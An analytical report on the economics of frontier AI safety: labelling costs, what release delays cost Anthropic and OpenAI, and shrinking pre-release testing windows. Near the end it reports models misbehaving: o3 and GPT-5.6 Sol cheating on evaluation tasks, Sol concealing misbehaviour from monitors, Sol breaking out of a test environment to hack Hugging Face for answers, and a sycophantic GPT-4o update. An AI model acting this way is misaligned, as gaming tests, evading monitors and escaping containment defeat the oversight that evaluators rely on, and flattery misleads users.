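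Lambert describes human data as noisy but low in bias. People make many mistakes, but different people make different ones. If each worker independently misses a slur one time in ten, a majority vote among three workers misses it only about 3 percent of the time. A model that doesn't recognise a slur in a regional dialect will probably miss it every time, so buying more labels from it won't help.

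Lee and colleagues tried to improve AI judgements of summaries by having the model produce 16 varied explanations for each judgement and averaging the results. The model's agreement with people fell from 78 percent with a single explanation to between 73 and 76 percent.

Errors of this kind can also get past a hybrid system. Xu and colleagues send people the cases where the reward model and the AI label conflict. If the judging model consistently labels some subtle form of abuse as acceptable, the reward model may learn to do the same, and the two will agree. People also check some pairs with strong agreement, but these make up fewer than 0.1 percent of all pairs. This check should reveal a judging model that gets the whole task wrong, but it could easily miss errors limited to a rare kind of case.

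Developers that use an AI judge to label data can reduce the risk of unnoticed mistakes by paying people to check a random sample of the labels, including those the judge rated as certain. They can also hire workers who speak the languages and know the communities where the judge is weakest. Both cost far less than labelling everything by hand, but a developer that wants to save money may not look for mistakes the judge hasn't flagged.

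### Where developers save money

Outsourcing to poorly paid workers is well documented, at least in the Sama case, but it's harder to show that competition between AI developers caused the low pay. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and Sama decided how much of that went to workers, in a city where wages were already low. OpenAI could have insisted that workers be paid more. At the contract rate, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work, so paying the workers an extra $10 an hour would have added $160,000, which is tiny compared with what OpenAI spends on computing.

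The replacement of human feedback with AI feedback is also well documented, and cost is one reason for it. Lambert reports that human data is difficult to buy as well as expensive, because suppliers favour large or famous customers and some deliver what they promised only after a threat of legal action. Lambert also says that developers probably waste millions of dollars on data they never use. Small developers therefore have good reason to use AI feedback instead. AI feedback spares people from reading abuse, but it also removes a source of income for workers with few alternatives.

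There is much less evidence that developers train on less safety data to save money. Cheaper labels could just as easily lead them to use more. Touvron and colleagues found that Meta's reward models were still improving as Meta added comparisons, so it stopped when more data would still have helped. But every developer has to stop at some point, and Touvron and colleagues don't say that cost was the reason. Sama cancelled its labelling work for OpenAI eight months early, but price doesn't seem to have been the cause.

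Meta paid for more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2, but it held back the 34-billion-parameter model, one of four sizes, because it hadn't had enough time to test it with prompts meant to provoke harmful responses.

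## What a delayed release costs

A month's delay costs a developer far more in lost sales than in extra testing, and those sales are hard to make up later because models go out of date quickly. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that more than 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from model versions it had released in the previous six months. If a version would sell strongly for 26 weeks and its successor still arrives on schedule, a four-week delay cuts that selling time by about 15 percent. If the successor is also four weeks late, the version gets its full 26 weeks, but every later model is delayed too.

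A firm that releases late can also lose customers to competitors, though in a fast-growing market it may mainly miss out on new business. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and fell behind Anthropic's for the first time. In the third quarter OpenAI's revenue grew almost 50 percent, while Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, steep price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. But Anthropic still added $5.4 billion to its quarterly revenue, compared with OpenAI's $3.3 billion, so OpenAI may not have taken many customers from it.

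During a delay, the developer has to keep paying for computing and infrastructure, which cost Anthropic roughly $750 million a week in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. This total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

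A delay postpones revenue that would help pay these bills, though it doesn't increase them. Anthropic has already promised to pay for its chips, so it can't cut that spending as soon as sales fall. It can use spare chips for research and cancel some contracts. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, either side can end Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave if demand collapsed, but the notice period is too long for cancelling to save money during a six-week delay.

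Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that delaying or limiting its models could slow its gains against rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making a stronger claim, that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Delaying a public release needn't slow progress toward that goal, because employees can use the finished model while customers wait. Delaying training does slow it, but the company loses no sales until the model's original release date.

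### The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's figures come from the amended prospectus it filed on 2 November 2026, and OpenAI's come from press reports of what it told investors. The adjusted results leave out some expenses, including share-based pay for employees.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
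| Adjusted operating result | About $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | 15% | −109% |

The revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

Without the adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It mainly blamed $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under its longer contracts. It also took a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million.

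OpenAI's position is much weaker. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, notes that the adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, and that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. Cape Fear Advisors puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion and its costs at $34 billion. OpenAI therefore depends on outside money even when it releases its models on time.

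### The cost of one week

Anthropic earned 80% of its $17 billion for the quarter from recent model versions, which is $13.6 billion, or a little over $1 billion a week. A week's delay would cost that much only if the customers who wanted the new version bought nothing while they waited.

Most customers would keep using the old model. The 80 percent figure measures how quickly customers move to new versions, not how much more they spend on them. Suppose the older versions keep 90 percent of the sales and the developer loses the other 10 percent, or $100 million. Some of that revenue would only be delayed, since a bank that plans to rewrite its old software with the new model can start a week later. If a third of the $100 million arrives later, the delay costs about $70 million.

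Losing customers to a rival could cost far more. If customers who account for 2 percent of the $1 billion in weekly revenue leave during the delay and stay away for a year, the developer loses $20 million a week for 52 weeks, or just over $1 billion.

| What happens during a one-week delay | Lost revenue |
|---|---|
| Customers buy nothing in place of the new version | $1 billion |
| Older versions keep 90% of the sales | $100 million |
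| Older versions keep 90%, and a third of the rest arrives later | About $70 million |
| The same, but customers worth 2% of sales also leave for a year | About $1.1 billion |

Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real shares, so these are only illustrations. In these examples, the cost depends much more on whether customers leave than on the sales missed that week. Even the cost in the last row could be too low for a customer whose spending is rising. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means customers Anthropic already had a year earlier now spend around nine times as much.

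Anthropic's growth rate gives another estimate. Growth of 47 percent in a quarter is about 3 percent a week. If all of that growth came from new versions, and delaying a release by a week delayed the growth by a week, revenue would be about 3 percent lower, or about $500 million over a $17 billion quarter. The loss would continue until the company caught up. But some of the growth surely came from customers who would have signed up for an older version, so the true loss is probably smaller.

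Even in the table's cheapest case, a delay is expensive compared with safety training. At InstructGPT's ratio, safety fine-tuning would have used about $7 million of computing at Anthropic in 2025. The company's spending on computing has since grown more than fivefold, which would make the figure about $40 million a year. A one-week delay costs more than that, at $70 million, and a four-week delay would cost $280 million. The ratio may be several times too low for current models, and lost revenue overstates lost profit if the spare computing has another use. Still, a manager would save more by shortening testing than by reducing fine-tuning.

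A delay can also earn money if the developer uses it to improve the model. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked three of Anthropic's models in 2026, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Another month spent fixing faults that users notice might pay for itself, but a month spent testing for rare dangers that customers never see probably won't.

### How investors add to the pressure

A company raising money has to show growth by a particular date. Delaying a launch from September to October might cost it little money over the full year, but it takes revenue out of the quarter that investors are about to examine.

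OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027 and is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with the first $11 billion already raised, according to The Straits Times. In October 2026 it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) describes this as $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month earlier. A shortfall that large gives managers a strong reason to avoid delaying the next launch.

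A delay that loses few sales can also cost shareholders much more if it changes their expectations. Anthropic's share sale in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, so investors are paying mostly for growth that hasn't happened yet. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes one investment manager who found the valuation "too rich", partly because nobody knows how well the company can defend its position. If a delay convinced investors that Anthropic was losing its lead and the shares fell by 1 percent, shareholders would lose $15 billion, far more than a week's sales.

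There is some evidence that investors punish slower growth. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4 percent after news of its third-quarter revenue. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a race between largely unregulated companies for market share and investors' cash is likely to lead to the worst possible outcomes.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November, after the company announced that it would put off training its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may have affected the price. The company was also delaying the start of training, not withholding a finished product from customers. One morning's trading isn't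 enough to separate these explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that shareholders always punish caution.

Anthropic had also given investors some warning. Its amended prospectus said the company might "imminently" reach the point at which its safety framework treats AI as dramatically accelerating progress. People who bought shares after reading this had less reason to be surprised by a delay or to sue over one.

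### What lets a firm wait

Anthropic can easily afford to lose a few weeks' sales. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. Its operating expenses that quarter were $17.5 billion, so it could have covered expenses at that level for more than two years with no revenue. It then sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, which brought in about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). An analysis in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* likewise found that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing.

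Reserves protect a firm from running out of money, but not from falling behind competitors. They also come from investors who expect the company to grow enough to meet its commitments, and $895 billion is several times Anthropic's reserves.

The founders' voting control protects managers from impatient shareholders, and in Mowshowitz's reading it will last as long as enough of the founders stay. Control then passes to the company's trust, which he describes as a good governance body but not a safety body. The trust could be more or less willing than the founders to give up revenue for safety.

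Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to accept a costly delay but doesn't require them to. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Any such discount didn't keep the shares from selling at $83, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had expected.

None of these protections changes what the founders want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that the company has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission. He also argues that a careful company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them. A founder who believes this has a reason to avoid delays even if they don't care about money. If Anthropic waits and a less careful company takes the lead, Anthropic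 loses sales and some of its power to improve how others behave.

### Leaders, followers and other developers

The leading firm often loses the least revenue by waiting, because customers who leave would have to accept a worse model. Fortune (2026) reports that between April and June 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos, its most capable class of models, from the public, partly because it considered them too dangerous to release. Its revenue still grew by 144 percent that quarter. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but customers spent more on the older models even without it. The leader loses this advantage once a rival catches up, so it has more reason to hurry when it expects a strong competing release.

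A follower earns less from its current models, so it loses fewer sales if it delays a release by a week. But it may have more to gain from a launch, because a better model can win back customers and reassure investors. OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter suggests that a firm can regain lost ground within months, which makes falling behind less frightening. However, The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the recovery to demand for OpenAI's more recent models and its business products, so a follower might instead conclude that it should release as soon as possible.

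Google can use profits from its other businesses to pay its AI developers during a delay. Its rival Anthropic has also committed to spending about $121 billion on Google's cloud services, so a customer who leaves Google's model for Claude may still bring Google some revenue. This financial cushion is shrinking, however. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Managers at these companies may then face harder questions about when AI will start to pay for itself.

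An open-weight developer, which publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download and run, usually loses less revenue by delaying a release because many of its users never pay it. Several leading Chinese developers release models this way, and according to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Their income comes from consumer apps, access to models, work for businesses and governments, licences, and indirectly from cloud services and advertising. A delay could still hurt an open-weight developer if programmers build their products on a rival's model in the meantime, and a small firm has less cash to cover its expenses while it waits.

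Extra testing is also more valuable before an open-weight release than before a hosted one. If Anthropic discovers a dangerous flaw after launch, it can add a classifier or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

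## Whether safety testing has become shorter

A week's delay can cost a large developer tens of millions of dollars in sales, which gives it a financial reason to shorten testing. According to press reports, OpenAI has cut its testing from months to days. But "testing time" can mean several things, and a company can cut one without cutting the others.

The time between the end of training and release limits how long anyone can test the finished model. External evaluators usually get less time than that, because the developer decides when to give them access. Developers often give them a checkpoint, a copy saved before training was complete, and keep working on the model. Evaluators could then spend a month testing without ever seeing the version that customers use.

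### Six months for GPT-4 and days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and external evaluators only days to assess new models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). It reported that testing GPT-4 two years earlier had taken up to six months. Someone involved in that work said testers had found some dangerous abilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. OpenAI was preparing to release o3, a reasoning model, as early as the following week. Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

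The contrast between six months for GPT-4 and "less than a week" for o3 is real, but the two figures measure slightly different things. OpenAI finished GPT-4's original training in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023. It spent those months making the model more useful and building safeguards as well as testing, so the six months is nearly the whole time from training to release. The o3 figure is the time that particular testers had with the model, which varied between testers. OpenAI wrote in o3's system card that METR's external evaluation spanned 15 days, which is about a twelfth of six months but more than twice as long as the headline figure.

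METR said it had evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time" and with only simple tools, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. TechCrunch later clarified that METR hadn't meant it got less time for o3 than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model, after some readers took the statement to mean that METR's access was shrinking. The correction appears in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

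The Financial Times also reported that testing had become less thorough. OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models, for example one with extra training in biology, to see what a determined misuser could get out of them. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had done this only with older, less capable models. The lack of such tests on newer models may matter more than the length of the testing period, because extra time doesn't help if the tests aren't run.

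OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, and that no agreed standard required the fine-tuning tests.

Automation saves a lot of time on some safety testing. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had another model screen 385 test runs for cheating. The screening model flagged 27 runs, and people confirmed cheating in 14 of them. They had to read only 7 percent of the runs closely. In an earlier check, the same screening method had caught 95 percent of known cases.

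With enough computing power, testers can also run many attempts at once, so 300 attempts take no longer than 24 and are more likely to reveal rare behaviour. METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1 percent of its attempts at tasks. At that rate, a tester has a 21 percent chance of seeing cheating at least once in 24 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 300.

Faster computers help much less when testers don't know what to look for. If GPT-4's testers needed two months because someone first had to think of the right question, automation wouldn't have shortened the search much. It would help with the next model, since testers could check for the same ability on the first day.

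### GPT-4o's launch date

The most detailed account of rushed testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Three people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already fixed the launch date. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before those tests began, according to the Sun Journal's version of the article. The tests took about a week. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* reports that a member of the team responsible called the timing "squeezed". One of the anonymous sources said "We basically failed at the process", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

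OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its safety staff but denied cutting corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. That response does not contradict the claim that the tests took a week, but the week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, more than 100 external red-teamers, people who try to provoke harmful output, also worked with successive versions from early March. They had about two months before the launch, though not with the finished model.

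Several lawsuits have since repeated the one-week figure. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. According to PPC Land, they say its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to the day before a Google announcement and compressed months of planned testing into seven days. Florida made similar claims in June 2026 and also alleged that Altman had personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time (Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*).

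These filings are allegations, and they add little independent evidence about the week of testing. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a man who survived a suicide attempt, relies on press reports for its account of the testing. It also says a tester called GPT-4o's shortened testing "reckless", but the person who said this to the Financial Times was talking about o3. The claim that Altman overruled his staff would be important if true, but the complaint names no witness to it. In the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

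Sworn testimony about OpenAI's safety reviews came out in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed review by the company's deployment safety board (Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). Musk's lawyer also argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more on products (Piedmont Exedra). This testimony bears on whether OpenAI skipped reviews, not on how long it tested GPT-4o, so the Washington Post's reporting is still the best evidence for the one-week figure.

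### Testing periods from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the testing periods that developers, evaluators and journalists have reported. Dashes mark missing information. Each date is the model's release date, except for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, where it is the date of METR's report.

| Model | Date | Testers and reported time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Testers in general: up to 6 months | Earlier version (METR) |
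| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Internal, catastrophic risks: about 1 week. External red-teamers: about 2 months before release | Successive versions (red-teamers) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR: about 10 days | — |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 1 week | Earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR: 15 days. Some testers: less than a week | Earlier versions (METR) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | External: 1 week | — |
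| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: 4 weeks | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | External: a week or less | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: 2 weeks | Earlier version, then final |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | — | Final version (METR) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | — | — |

The figures for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max come from METR. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for the two Claude models. The external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception.

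METR's testing time with OpenAI's models has not declined steadily since GPT-4. It went from about 10 days to 7, then 15, 28 and 14. The large fall came between GPT-4 and the models of 2024, but the earlier figure rests on one model, GPT-4, and a loosely defined six months. Short access has been normal since then. Only GPT-5's four weeks match the 20 business days that a European code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

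The gaps are largest for the newest models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a joint evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 but none of GPT-6 Astra, though other evaluators may have tested it. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated as posing a "critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). Without the missing figures, readers cannot tell whether external evaluators now get more or less time than in 2025. The table also leaves out models that developers withheld from the public, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

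Even less information is available about the time between the end of training and release. When METR forecast the progress of OpenAI's models in late 2025, it assumed that the company might have been using similarly capable models internally for 60 days before release, but this was a cautious guess. The interval can also grow. OpenAI announced in early August 2026 that it was delaying Astra to strengthen its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and began releasing it about four weeks later.

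A reported testing period can be longer than the time evaluators could use. METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max began on 4 November 2025, when OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint. OpenAI provided a newer checkpoint on 7 November and confirmed on 11 November that it was the final one. On 12 November, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a first draft of its report on 14 November and published the report on 19 November. Most of the report's results date from that final week.

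Testing an earlier version is not new either. When METR (then part of another organisation) tested GPT-4, it didn't have the final version, and OpenAI's system card acknowledged that the final version had improved in relevant ways. A former technical employee of OpenAI called testing earlier versions bad practice. But unless the developer delays the release, a longer testing period has to start earlier, when the model is less like the one customers will get. Charnock and colleagues list this as a drawback of giving evaluators 20 business days. A developer could avoid the problem by giving evaluators an early version to prepare their tests on, then a shorter period with the final one.

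### Late and missing system cards

Without a system card, outsiders can't check what a company tested before it started selling a model. Developers have published several cards weeks after release, and the clearest cases date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Released | System card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024, 87 days later |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025, 23 days later |
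| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), experimental version | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, 22 days later |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, 42 days later |

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Google said it hadn't published a card for its Gemini model because the model was experimental, although people could already use it. Under both explanations, the developer decides which releases need a card.

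A late system card may only mean that the company was slow to write up finished tests. But some testing of GPT-4o continued after its launch. External red-teamers worked until late June, more than a month after the public release, and METR's report came out in August. Developers also add to cards after publishing them. OpenAI added a section on o3's reasoning on 24 April 2025, eight days after the model's release.

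### What evaluators cannot do in three weeks

Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with one to three weeks can usually identify only obvious weaknesses. They can run public benchmarks, try known tricks and get a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build tools suited to the model or repeat runs that failed.

Evaluators test an AI agent inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, open files and keep track of a long task. Faults in the scaffold can make the model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, and 42 of its 60 failures happen because it writes commands in a format the scaffold can't read. Those 42 failures don't show whether the model could do the tasks, so with a better scaffold it might complete anywhere from 40 to 82. The evaluator has to fix the format,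 run the tasks again and find the next fault. This takes several rounds, and each round depends on the one before.

When METR tested o1-preview in 2024, the model did no better than the best public model METR had already tested. But METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on its abilities, because small changes to the scaffold had improved the results substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. This is a serious gap in a safety test, since a developer deciding on a release needs to know what skilled users could get the model to do.

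Two weeks was tight even for METR's established tests. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was initially 2 hours 42 minutes, but rose to 3 hours 28 minutes after METR reviewed failed runs and removed seven faulty tasks. METR also wanted to know whether the model would do better in OpenAI's own scaffold, but couldn't make a fully fair comparison during the assessment.

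A developer can partly make up for a shorter evaluation by sharing information with the evaluator. METR gave OpenAI a list of questions, such as whether training had suppressed any relevant abilities, and relied on the answers without verifying them. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that this list increased its confidence in its GPT-5 results. But relying on the developer's word also makes an evaluation less independent.

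More staff could also make up for some of the missing days. Charnock and colleagues assume a fixed number of evaluators, so more time means more hours of expert work. Ten people can read transcripts faster than two, but they still have to wait for the first results before designing a follow-up test.

### Whether shorter testing misses more

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether longer testing finds more dangerous abilities, for instance by giving similar teams the same model for one week and for six. The most direct evidence that it does is a report that GPT-4's testers found some dangerous abilities after two months. The report comes from one anonymous person, and the published accounts don't say what the abilities were.

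Evaluators' own statements also suggest this. METR expected that o3 would have scored higher with more effort from its testers, and thought the same might be true of o1-preview. Evaluators have some reason to ask for more time, since their reputation depends on catching problems, but they also have a reason to be polite to developers, whose permission they need to test the next model. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's reports, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

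Problems that emerge after release are harder to interpret. The lawsuits over GPT-4o describe conversations that became more dangerous over several weeks, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. The Raine complaint notes that GPT-4o had a perfect score on one of its original safety tests, and argues that the later GPT-5 system card showed that those tests were inadequate. If the original tests consisted mainly of short exchanges, another month of testing would have helped little unless testers had used it to design tests with longer conversations.

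An external evaluator saw a warning sign in GPT-5.6 Sol before the model took part in a hack. METR (2026) had access to the final version and one without safeguards, and caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The model also concealed misbehaviour. METR nevertheless judged that the model's abilities on software and research tasks weren't significantly beyond those of other leading models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal answers, according to Fortune (2026).

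A longer evaluation might have shown how far the model would go. However, METR had concentrated on capabilities, and it thought that training might teach models to hide misbehaviour from monitors instead of stopping the misbehaviour. It expected this problem to get worse with future models. It wrote that traditional testing before release can't rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. An extra month of testing wouldn't rule it out without that access.

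Drug regulation offers a rough comparison with much more data. A 1992 law led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to adopt deadlines for deciding on new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in that window had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons of drugs approved at other times. Such withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers made corrections but stood by the general pattern.

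The study suggests that a fixed date leads reviewers to settle doubts too quickly at the end. It isn't evidence that short reviews are dangerous, because a drug approved just before its deadline has often had a longer review than one approved months earlier. The finding could also arise because difficult applications take longest and so reach the deadline more often. If the fixed date is the cause, the closest parallel in AI is GPT-4o, whose testers were working towards a launch that their leaders had already scheduled. The pressure on a developer's internal testers is probably greater than on FDA reviewers, who don't work for the company selling the drug.

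### Other reasons for shorter testing

A developer may need less time to test a model that is only slightly better than its last one. METR used this argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create the dangers it was looking for, and the new model's time horizon was only 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's, so METR could concentrate on checking that nothing important had changed. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that limited access may be enough for a minor update, while a big jump in ability calls for more. A two-week evaluation of a minor update is therefore easier to defend than a one-week test of a major release.

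Evaluators also reuse their tests. METR spent years building its collection of tasks and could run 170 of them on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without writing any from scratch. GPT-4's testers had far fewer existing tests to use, so some of the drop in testing time from six months surely comes from greater efficiency.

That gain disappears when existing tests can no longer measure what a model can do. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Evaluators need new tasks to test a model like this, and a few weeks isn't enough time to develop them.

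Some testing now happens during training, so a short final testing period can be the end of a longer process, but outsiders can confirm that only if the developer publishes the dates. External evaluators who get a checkpoint during training can warn the developer while there is still time to change the model. In its summary of METR's work on o3, OpenAI acknowledges that testing only after training has finished gives limited assurance.

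Companies can also catch problems after release. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol had picked up incidents, and that the company shared them. METR has also said that testing before release isn't enough by itself to manage the risks. But when a company relies on monitoring the public's use, users encounter the fault first. The Lines complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems recorded a mentally ill man's conversations for weeks as he deteriorated, and never blocked or ended one.

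## When firms released under pressure and when they held back

The length of a test doesn't show why a company stopped testing. Competition, better tools or impatience could each explain the short tests of GPT-4o and o3. For a few decisions in 2025 and 2026, though, companies or insiders have described what managers knew beforehand, who objected and what the company stood to gain.

### A GPT-4o update that flattered users

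On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the cause in a post-mortem on 2 May. It had added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. People tend to reward replies that agree with them, so the model learned to agree more. The new signal weakened the influence of OpenAI's main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

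Before the release, the update had done well on standard tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to confirm or dismiss the concern. Managers relied on the trial results, and the company later called this the wrong decision. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had been more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, which is a commercial reason to prefer the update. But a company with no rivals would also want its users to return, so the case is better evidence of revenue pressure than of competitive pressure.

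The quick withdrawal fits the view that customers punish developers for faults they can see. However, users had also helped cause the fault by rewarding individual flattering replies with their clicks. A developer that trains a model on what users like in the moment can end up with one that users dislike once they notice the pattern.

Making the model less flattering seems to have made it less appealing to users. According to the same New York Times article, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He set a goal of raising daily use by 5 percent by the end of the year.

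### What OpenAI's staff wanted before GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3, a strong competitor to OpenAI's models, on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who asked for a later date.

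The employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model, which could include making it safer. People sometimes cite the release as a case of skipped safety work, but the report doesn't say that anyone asked for more safety testing. OpenAI also disputed the link to Google. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer and business products, said the model had been in development for months and that the code red wasn't the reason it came out that week.

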